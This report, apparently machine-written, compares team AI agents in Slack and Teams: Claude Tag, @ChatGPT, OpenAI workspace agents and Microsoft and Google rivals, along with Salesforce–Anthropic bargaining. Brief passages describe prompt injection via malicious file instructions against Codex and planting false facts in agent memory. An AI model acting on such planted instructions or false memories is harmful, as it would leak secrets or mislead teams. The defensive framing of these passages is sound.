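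Anthropic went public on 19 November at $83 a share, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion. That valuation presumably includes about $107 billion of new shares that Anthropic sold in the offering and in a private sale alongside it, which didn't add to the value of existing shareholders' holdings. Scaling the $5 billion in proportion to the valuation without those shares gives about $7.2 billion. Including them would overstate the estimate at $7.8 billion.

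Fortune reported that by 4 December the shares were about 45% above the offer price. At that price, the stake would be worth roughly $10.5 billion. Both estimates assume that Bloomberg's figure was right and that Salesforce has not bought or sold shares since June.

Even $7.2 billion would pay for 24 years of tokens at this year's expected rate of spending. But Salesforce won't realize the gain until it sells its stake, and the stake gives it no control over Anthropic. Anthropic's seven co-founders keep control through a single special share, Lichtenberg reports, and even Amazon, which owns 14.6% of the company, has no vote.

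Salesforce's investment gives it a good reason to be pleased with Anthropic's success, but it would offset very little of the loss if customers left for Anthropic. If Claude Tag added $10 billion to Anthropic's value, a 0.5% stake would gain $50 million. If that $10 billion had come from Salesforce's own business, the gain would replace half a cent of each dollar lost. The Next Web argued in June that Salesforce benefits whichever company's AI products capture the value, which is true only to a very small extent.

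### Claudeforce

Claudeforce extends the partnership to people who aren't using Slack. With its first product, the Salesforce in Claude plugin, a salesperson could ask which deals need attention, get a plan based on the calls and emails on record, and have Claude update the deal afterwards.

The plugin connects to Salesforce through Headless 360. Claude sends a request using the Model Context Protocol, and Salesforce applies the user's existing permissions and the company's business rules before it returns data or changes a record. An administrator sets up the connection once for the whole team. The company decides how freely Claude can make changes.

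Salesforce promises "zero data retention" for the plugin on three families of Claude models. A company whose rules on stored data prevent it from using Claude Tag may therefore be able to use Salesforce in Claude, but without the shared memory and the channel.

It's unclear whether the plugin has moved beyond its pilot customers to the open beta planned for September. In mid-November, Navirum wrote that Salesforce "now runs inside Claude", and in December Wheatley listed Claude among Salesforce's existing integrations. Both suggest the plugin is in use, but neither confirms that the open beta began on time. Versions for service, marketing and other departments were still marked "coming soon" in August, so companies may need to ask Salesforce what is available to them.

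Claude can reason about a sale, but it can't know that a customer's contract ends in six weeks unless it can read the contract. Salesforce gives Claude that access and, in return, stays useful to people who prefer to work in Claude. Benioff argued in August that the leading models "depend on" customer records software and reported a sixfold rise in agents' calls to Salesforce's systems, according to Millward (2026), in *Salesforce CEO Benioff Says ‘Apps Are Not Dying’ As AI Drives CRM*. A call can be a single lookup, so the rise shows more activity but doesn't measure how much customers pay for it.

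This access is not exclusive to Anthropic. Salesforce already offers a similar connection for Microsoft's Copilot. On 2 December, just over three months after Claudeforce, it introduced ChatGPTforce, which brings Salesforce's data into OpenAI's ChatGPT.

### What each company could withhold

Salesforce has its strongest hold over Claude Tag because it owns Slack, the only application where people can use Claude Tag. Even without removing its rival, Salesforce could slow Claude Tag down, give Slackbot a better place on the screen or stop Claude from opening code channels.

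Salesforce also controls access to the messages. In 2025, Slack restricted outside firms' bulk use of them, which makes it hard for a rival to copy a customer's whole archive and search the copy instead of Slack, even if the customer wants that. An outside agent has to keep requesting the data it needs from Slack, and Slack can change the terms. This matters more as teams rely on Claude Tag to find old decisions. If Slack restricted its access, Claude Tag would still have its own notes and transcripts, but it would have trouble finding anything it hadn't already read.

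Using this power would hurt Salesforce. Customers who had built routines around Claude Tag would blame Salesforce if those routines stopped working. 董 argues that Salesforce and Microsoft admit Anthropic's agent largely because customers might otherwise move to a platform that supports it. That threat is weak while no other platform supports it, but Salesforce also has to consider the other companies whose agents make Slack attractive, since they would have reason to worry that Salesforce would do the same to them.

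Anthropic's main power over Salesforce comes from supplying Slackbot's model. If Anthropic raised its prices, Salesforce couldn't immediately pass the increase on to customers who had agreed to a fixed price per person. Salesforce could move some requests to another model, but it would first have to repeat the testing it did for Claude.

Salesforce has other reasons to keep alternatives to Claude ready. The US Defense Department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to give the military unrestricted use of its models. Navirum cites this dispute as evidence that customers can lose access to a model for reasons unrelated to its quality. This risk is particularly relevant to Slackbot, since Salesforce chose Claude partly so that it could sell Slackbot to federal agencies.

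Anthropic has many other ways to reach customers. Sales through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft brought in about 44% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. All three also invest in Anthropic and compete with it, so it is used to relationships like the one it has with Salesforce, and those three are far larger. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion on computing from Amazon over about ten years, more than 360 times Salesforce's expected token bill for 2026.

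Some Salesforce and Anthropic products depend heavily on the other company, though neither company as a whole does. Claude Tag would have nowhere to run if Slack excluded it, while Slackbot could switch to another model after some months of work. Salesforce therefore has the stronger bargaining position in Slack for now, and Anthropic has the most to gain from making Claude Tag available outside Slack.

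### Whether Claude Tag reached Microsoft Teams

Anthropic does not appear to have released the Teams version. The headline of 董's 1 July article described Claude Tag as connecting to Teams, and the summary treated the integration as complete, but the article itself, citing The Information, said only that it was about to happen. In early December, Anthropic's guide still listed only Slack.

Neither company has explained the delay. Microsoft sells its own assistant in Teams, so it has the same conflict of interest as Salesforce. Anthropic may also have found the technical work harder than expected, since Claude Tag's permissions, notes and routines are all organized around Slack's channels.

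Releasing Claude Tag on Teams would change the bargaining more than any other step the two companies have discussed. For example, a company that uses both Slack and Teams after a merger could choose Claude Tag as its agent in both, then consider whether it still needed both applications. Salesforce would also find it much harder to threaten to restrict Claude Tag, because customers could use it in Teams instead.

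### Does openness make Slack stronger or easier to replace?

Keenan, the paid adviser to Salesforce, makes the fullest case for letting rivals into Slack, arguing that no agent yet satisfies customers and no model keeps its lead longer than one release. A company that relies entirely on its own agent will probably fall behind at some point. Salesforce can instead offer Slackbot, Claude, ChatGPT and others, and keep the customer whichever is ahead.

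This argument is convincing for now. A team that wants Claude's help with a bug and Slackbot's help with a sales call can get both without leaving Slack. If Slack banned Claude Tag, the team would still want Claude and might start working in Anthropic's own application instead.

However, people may come to value the agent more than the place where they use it. 董 warns that software platforms risk becoming pipes that carry another company's product without sharing in its value. If Claude has learned a team's habits, runs its weekly reports and does much of its work, the team might accept a different chat app as long as it could keep using Claude. Slack would then have to compete on price, because its service would look much the same as its rivals'.

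Slack still has some protection from this because it holds years of messages, channel memberships, connections to other software, and channels that companies share with customers and suppliers. Moving all of that is much harder than installing an agent. The protection weakens as the useful parts of those conversations end up in documents, code and notes that an agent can read without going through Slack.

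Slack has more to lose from openness to partners than Salesforce as a whole. Salesforce in Claude lets a salesperson see the same records without opening Slack, but the employer still pays Salesforce for those records. Salesforce could therefore benefit from its partnerships even if Slack became less important to it. An early sign would be customers keeping Claude Tag but moving to a cheaper Slack plan without Slackbot.

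Keenan expects this open period to last 12 to 18 months from June 2026. Once one company has a clear lead in AI, it will need its rivals less and have more reason to shut them out. The forecast is speculative, but Keenan's advice to avoid long commitments to any one product is sound, since both companies are still changing their prices and rules. A customer that signs a three-year Slack contract this winter will be committed until late 2029, about two years after the date by which Keenan expects companies to start shutting rivals out.

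## How agents from OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and smaller firms compare

OpenAI sells the closest rival to Claude Tag. Since September 2026, teams have been able to type @ChatGPT in a Slack channel and get an answer from a shared assistant. The assistant also works in Microsoft Teams, which Claude Tag does not support. Microsoft and Google compete differently because they own workplace applications that a company can use instead of Slack.

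Buyers can compare these agents by who can steer them, whose permissions they use, what they remember, whether they act without being asked, where they work and how they are priced. Model benchmarks don't measure any of these things. Slackbot and Claude Tag run on the same family of models but differ on most of these points.

### What OpenAI offers teams in Slack

OpenAI has released several products for Slack in little more than a year. Its coding agent, Codex, came to Slack in October 2025, according to Neowin's *OpenAI Codex hits general availability with new Slack integration* (2025). An engineer tags @Codex in a channel or thread, and Codex gathers what it needs from the conversation and chooses a computing environment. It then replies with a link to the finished task in OpenAI's cloud service, according to OpenAI's *Codex now generally available*. Colleagues therefore have to leave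 Slack to examine the work.

*Codex in Slack and Linear* (2026), a guide for programmers, describes how a team prepares that environment. The team connects GitHub, chooses a repository, installs the Slack app and invites @Codex to a channel. Codex deletes passwords and keys stored as "secrets" before the agent starts work, so a malicious instruction in a file can't make the agent reveal them. Ordinary environment variables stay available throughout the task, so a key stored there by mistake isn't protected this way.

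OpenAI reported at the time that its engineers merged 70% more pull requests each week with Codex. This figure and Anthropic's 65% for Claude Tag can't show which agent is better, because OpenAI's is an increase in output and Anthropic's is one agent's share of the total.

OpenAI also released an app that put ChatGPT in a Slack sidebar, where users could search messages and files (Neowin). The app worked with each user's own ChatGPT account, which made it a personal agent like Slackbot.

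Workspace agents followed on 22 April 2026 as a research preview, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* date their general release to 22 May. A team builds a workspace agent for one repeated job, such as checking employees' requests for new software, and can use it in ChatGPT or add it to Slack channels.

@ChatGPT, launched on 29 September, is a general assistant that teams don't have to build for a particular job. 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 推出 ChatGPT 资料空间等 AI 协同工具* ("OpenAI launches ChatGPT Space and other AI collaboration tools"), reports that it can turn a discussion into a project brief, investigate a bug and prepare a fix for review, or post customer news every morning. Colleagues without a ChatGPT licence can join the conversation.

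OpenAI now tells people who used the sidebar app to ask their administrator about moving to @ChatGPT. Anthropic made a similar change with Claude Tag in June. Both companies now give their channel assistants separate accounts, which gives some support to Anthropic's argument that no single employee's permissions suit a shared conversation. OpenAI may also have simply followed Anthropic.

### The six questions

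The table covers the agents from Anthropic and OpenAI that a whole Slack channel can share.

| Agent | Who can steer it | Whose permissions it uses | What it remembers | Whether it acts unasked | Where it works | How it is charged |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Claude Tag | Anyone in the channel | Accounts an administrator connects, or the requester's own tools with approval | Channel notes, workspace notes and past sessions | Yes, by default | Slack | By tokens for work in channels |
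| @ChatGPT | Anyone in an enabled channel except guests | Accounts an administrator connects, or the requester's own apps with approval | Nothing at launch | No, though people can ask for regular posts | Slack and Microsoft Teams | Requires ChatGPT Business or Enterprise; rate for the assistant's work unclear |
| ChatGPT workspace agent | Anyone in the channel can give it work; its owner and editors control its instructions | In Slack, shared accounts that its builder connects | A separate memory for each chat or Slack channel | If its owner sets a schedule or lets it answer untagged messages | ChatGPT, Slack and customers' own software | A plan's included usage, then credits |

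Claude Tag and @ChatGPT are most alike in their permissions. According to OpenAI's *Using @ChatGPT in Slack and Microsoft Teams*, @ChatGPT runs through a service account, and the accounts that administrators connect determine what it can read and change. A product manager could therefore use @ChatGPT, like Claude Tag, to read a document that the manager can't open. @ChatGPT may also lack access to documents that an employee can open.

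Both assistants can ask to use an employee's connected apps for that employee's request. In Slack, @ChatGPT sometimes offers an "Allow for a week" button so the employee doesn't have to keep approving the same access. When several people are taking part, it may still ask whether a task is for that employee. Colleagues can't use the employee's apps by tagging @ChatGPT themselves, but they can read whatever it posts in the channel.

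A direct message to Claude Tag normally uses the person's own Claude account and tools, but one to @ChatGPT still goes to the organization's assistant. Administrators can choose the channels where people may start a conversation with @ChatGPT, but OpenAI warns that these limits don't apply to direct messages. Before a company connects its finance system to @ChatGPT, someone outside the finance team should check what it will reveal in a direct message.

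OpenAI is stricter than Anthropic about outsiders. @ChatGPT does not respond to Slack guests or work in channels that two companies share, while an administrator can allow Claude Tag to do both. An agency that runs its projects in channels shared with clients would have to use @ChatGPT in a separate internal channel. A company worried about contractors may prefer OpenAI's rule, since no administrator can loosen it by mistake.

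#### Memory and unasked work

@ChatGPT had no memory when it launched, and employees' personal ChatGPT memories don't carry over to it. A team that wants its reports in a table has to say so each time or have an administrator add the preference to the assistant's instructions, which is less convenient than asking Claude Tag to remember it. But without memory, a colleague can't plant a false fact that @ChatGPT later repeats in another channel.

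OpenAI's workspace agents have a memory, and *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* argues that they improve as teams use them, because people can correct them in conversation. OpenAI keeps what an agent learns in one Slack channel separate from other channels, so its memory is narrower than Claude Tag's workspace notes. An agent that helps both the sales and support channels would not remember a customer's news from one while working in the other, though it might find the same news in a tool connected to both.

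According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agents App in Slack*, the agent's owner can set it to "Respond to all relevant messages" or "Only reply when @mentioned". With the second setting, the agent can still answer relevant replies in a thread after someone has mentioned it there. Claude Tag behaves similarly when a team turns off its automatic replies.

In September, OpenAI introduced another kind of agent, Dots, which Keverenge describes as always on (*ChatGPT’s new Space wants to replace the copy-paste dance with Google Docs*, 2026). Dots may become a closer match for Claude Tag's ambient behaviour than @ChatGPT is. For now, Enterprise customers get Dots only as a beta that is off by default (Digital Matters, *ChatGPT Enterprise Admin Checklist*, 2026).

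#### The price

A standard ChatGPT Business seat costs $25 a month, or $20 a month if the company pays annually, and a company must buy at least two seats (OpenAI). Each seat includes some usage, after which the company can buy credits. Many Enterprise customers pay for all their use with credits instead.

It is less clear what a company pays for @ChatGPT itself. OpenAI's guide to the assistant doesn't list a price for its work, and people without a seat can take part in its conversations, so a company may not be able to estimate its bill from the number of seats. A company with 20 seats and 200 people in Slack could ask OpenAI which allowance the other 180 would use.

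OpenAI's published rates for workspace agents using GPT-5.5, a model it offered in the spring, were 125 credits per million tokens read and 750 per million written. At those rates, an agent that read 100,000 tokens and wrote 5,000 would have used 16.25 credits. OpenAI put a typical run at between 5 and 25 credits. Runs started in Slack were free until June, so a company that tested an agent there in May would have learned little about its eventual cost.

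### How a team builds, shares and approves an agent

A workspace agent differs from Claude Tag mainly in who sets it up. An administrator connects Claude Tag's tools, and people in the channel decide what jobs to give it. A workspace agent has a builder, often an ordinary employee, who chooses its job, instructions and connections before colleagues use it.

According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business*, an agent's builder starts from a template or describes the job, and ChatGPT drafts a plan. After correcting the plan, the builder adds apps, files and skills, then tests the agent with a sample request. Nobody else can use the agent until the builder creates and shares it.

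The owner can let individual colleagues or whole groups chat with the agent or edit it. People who can chat with it can also see its instructions, so it is unwise to put confidential information in them. Editors can change the instructions and publish a new version, but only the owner can delete the agent, set up its Slack channels or let someone else edit it. Once the agent is in Slack, only the owner can add or change its apps.

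Editors share one draft, but ChatGPT doesn't merge their changes. If two people edit at the same time, the second gets a warning and must load the newer version, which replaces any unsaved work. OpenAI keeps earlier versions, so the team can return to one that worked.

#### Who approves what

"Approval" here can mean approving an agent before a company's employees use it, or approving each change before the agent makes it in another system.

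OpenAI handles the first through roles. Enterprise administrators have to turn on workspace agents, and can then choose which employees may run agents, build them or publish them in the company's directory. OpenAI's guide doesn't include a step for a second person to review a finished agent. A company that wants such a review could let many people build agents but only a few publish them. It would also need a rule for Slack, because an agent's owner can add it to a channel without listing it in the directory.

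By default, an agent built in ChatGPT asks before it changes anything in a connected app. The builder can remove this check for all actions or only for some. The builder can also add a constraint, such as letting the agent send email only to company addresses. ChatGPT turns the builder's description into a rule for the builder to review.

Constraints limit what the agent can request from an app but don't filter what the app sends back. In OpenAI's example, a builder stops an agent from searching email for the word "confidential", but the agent can still receive a confidential email through a different search. Companies should also limit what the agent's account can access.

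The account matters even more in Slack, where every app a workspace agent uses must have a shared connection. If a builder connects a personal Google account, everyone who can call the agent may be able to read that person's files. OpenAI warns builders about this several times and recommends service accounts. Tenable found a similar weakness in Claude Tag's setup, but only an administrator could make the mistake there, while any employee whose role allows shared connections could make it with a workspace agent.

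Slack's settings can also stop builders from adding agents. Each agent needs a handle, such as @complaints, which is technically a user group. Administrators therefore have to let ordinary members create user groups, which some companies may not want to allow.

OpenAI's product line is also changing quickly. In April, OpenAI promised an easy way to turn custom GPTs, its older tailored versions of ChatGPT, into workspace agents. By September, it planned to retire custom GPTs and move them to plugins instead. For many Enterprise customers, the retirement date is 11 December 2026 (OpenAI). A team that builds an agent now may want to keep a copy of the agent's instructions elsewhere.

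### A weekly summary of complaints

Suppose support staff at an online bicycle shop post customers' complaints in a Slack channel, and more arrive in a ticketing system. Every Friday, the team wants a summary of the complaints grouped by cause, and a new ticket for each recurring problem. On Tuesday, it wants a reminder of the tickets nobody has dealt with.

OpenAI's staff have built an agent for nearly the same job. Their Product Feedback Router monitors Slack, support channels and public forums, then writes prioritized tickets and a weekly summary.

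To set up an OpenAI agent, the support lead describes the job in the agent builder and connects the ticketing system through a service account. The lead then tests the agent on last week's complaints. If it counts a customer who wrote twice as two complaints, the lead can correct this before anyone else sees a summary. After testing, the lead adds the agent to the channel and sets the Friday and Tuesday schedules.

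With Claude Tag, an administrator first has to connect the ticketing system to the channel if it isn't already connected. Anyone in the channel can then ask for a summary every Friday and a reminder every Tuesday. The team can practise by asking for last week's summary first, but everyone in the channel can see the attempt.

**Opening the tickets.** The two agents can produce much the same summary, but by default OpenAI's agent asks before it creates a ticket. OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* explains that a personal scheduled task pauses until its user approves such an action, and a workspace agent presumably does too. If the support lead is on holiday, the tickets may not exist by Tuesday. The lead could let the agent create tickets without approval but still require it for emails to customers, since a mistaken ticket is much easier to correct than a mistaken email.

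The main limit on Claude Tag is the credential the administrator provides, which could let Claude create tickets but not delete them. The team could also ask Claude to wait for a person's approval, but Claude might lose track of that request, as it can with code merges.

The first report lists 30 complaints about late deliveries. A warehouse manager replies that eight of them came from one cancelled lorry and should count as one problem. Claude can revise the report in the thread and, if the manager asks, count complaints this way every week.

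The total would then fall from 30 to 23 without any customer getting a bicycle sooner. If the rule changed between two reports, the company might think its deliveries had improved. OpenAI's agent can also answer the manager in the thread and may remember the correction, but only the owner or an editor can change its written instructions, and the version history would show when they did. This control is worth the extra work for a figure that managers compare from week to week, but it would mostly slow people down in a one-off investigation.

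**Handling an urgent complaint.** On Wednesday, a customer reports that a brake failed. This can't wait until Friday, so the team needs an agent that watches the channel. Claude Tag may notice the message by itself, or the team can ask it to watch for safety problems. The owner of OpenAI's agent can let it answer all relevant messages.

A support worker could instead create a personal ChatGPT task that starts when a new message appears. According to OpenAI's *Using Slack in ChatGPT*, edits to a message don't trigger these tasks. If a colleague posts "unhappy with brakes" and later edits it to add that the customer crashed, the task won't start again. A user's event-triggered tasks can also run at most 30 times an hour in total, although ChatGPT may handle several messages in one run. A recall that brought 50 complaints in an hour could reach that limit. Because of these two restrictions,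 a safety alert shouldn't depend on this feature alone.

If a worker shares a personal task, each colleague who accepts it gets a separate copy. Later changes to the original don't reach the copies, and five people with the same task could each post a summary to the channel. OpenAI introduced team tasks in September partly to solve this. With a team task, authorized colleagues maintain one shared copy, using connections an administrator has approved.

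A team task would be the simplest choice if the company only wanted the Friday report. A workspace agent is more useful if people want to ask it questions during the week. OpenAI offers at least three ways to do this job, so its customers have to choose among them, as Salesforce's customers do among Slackbot, Coworker and Agentforce.

No independent tester appears to have compared these agents on a task like this. The bicycle company could try both on four weeks of past complaints already grouped by hand, then compare their errors and how long staff took to correct them. A model's score in mathematics or programming can't replace this test, because an agent without access to the ticketing system will miss complaints however capable its model is.

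### Microsoft and Google

Microsoft owns Teams and sells its own agents there, much as Salesforce does in Slack. In September 2025, Microsoft announced two agents for Teams. One works in channels and answers questions using their messages and meetings. The other, Facilitator, takes notes and tracks the agenda during meetings. The channel agent is more like Claude Tag than Facilitator is, because a whole team can use it.

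Some of Microsoft's agents can run on Claude. In the same month, Microsoft made Claude an alternative to OpenAI's models in Researcher, which writes long reports, and in Copilot Studio, where companies build agents they can use in Teams. These agents are still Microsoft products without Claude Tag's channel notes or access bundles, and customers manage them with Microsoft's controls.

@ChatGPT is now a competitor inside Teams, which weakens one possible explanation for Claude Tag's absence there, that Microsoft won't accept another company's shared agent. That explanation could still hold, because Microsoft is a large shareholder in OpenAI and may treat it differently from other companies. Microsoft also keeps some control, since employees have to connect a Microsoft account to @ChatGPT for certain file tasks, and OpenAI notes that a Microsoft administrator may need to approve the access.

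Google also owns the applications its agents work in, the Workspace suite, which includes Gmail, Drive and Google Chat. In December 2025 it released Workspace Studio, where employees describe a repeated job, such as sorting customers' emails, and Google's Gemini model builds an agent to do it. Workspace Studio is more like OpenAI's agent builder than like Claude Tag.

Google introduced the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, for larger projects, on the same day in April that OpenAI launched workspace agents. Claw Times' *OpenAI Launches Workspace Agents in ChatGPT, Replacing Custom GPTs with Team-Level Automation* (2026) contrasts OpenAI's agents, which teams create by describing them in ordinary language inside ChatGPT, with products that need a separate development platform. The contrast is less sharp because Google also has a simple builder, Workspace Studio.

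Many companies may choose an agent mainly based on where they already keep their files and conversations. A firm that keeps its documents in Microsoft's SharePoint and talks in Teams would have to adopt Slack before it could use Claude Tag. Few firms are likely to do that for one agent, especially now that @ChatGPT works in Teams.

### Rivals that need Slack and rivals that replace it

Viktor, an agent from a smaller company, works in both Slack and Teams. Like Claude Tag, it needs permission from a chat application's owner, but if it lost access to either Slack or Teams, it could still work in the other. Customers can try it without moving any conversations, and those who use it in Slack still pay Salesforce for Slack.

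OpenAI's products depend on Slack to different degrees. Workspace agents also run in ChatGPT, so a team that lost access to them in Slack could still use them there. But an agent that answers questions about Slack conversations needs Slack's data. ChatGPT can search that data by meaning only if the customer has one of Slack's two most expensive plans with AI search turned on. Otherwise, it searches by keyword, so a search for "late deliveries" might miss a message that says "my bike still hasn't come".

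Block, the financial technology company behind Square and Cash App, competes with Slack more directly. Its Buzz workspace is built for people and agents together. A team that moves to Buzz may no longer need Slack, so Salesforce could lose the subscription as well as the use of its assistant. Buzz is harder to sell than Viktor, because a whole team has to move its conversations before Buzz is much use, whereas a single channel can try Viktor.

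OpenAI may be heading the same way. ChatGPT Space, which it released with @ChatGPT in September, gives colleagues and agents shared pages to edit and comment on. Keverenge presents Space mainly as a way to avoid copying text between ChatGPT and Google Docs, so for now it competes more with document editors than with chat apps. But OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) describes ChatGPT as a "shared surface where humans and agents can collaborate", which is close to how Salesforce describes Slack.

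A team could already write its plan in Space, discuss changes in the comments and have ChatGPT update the plan from connected tools. It would probably still use Slack for quick questions and for talking to customers and suppliers. Slack would keep the team's subscription, but Slackbot and Claude Tag would find less of the team's work there.
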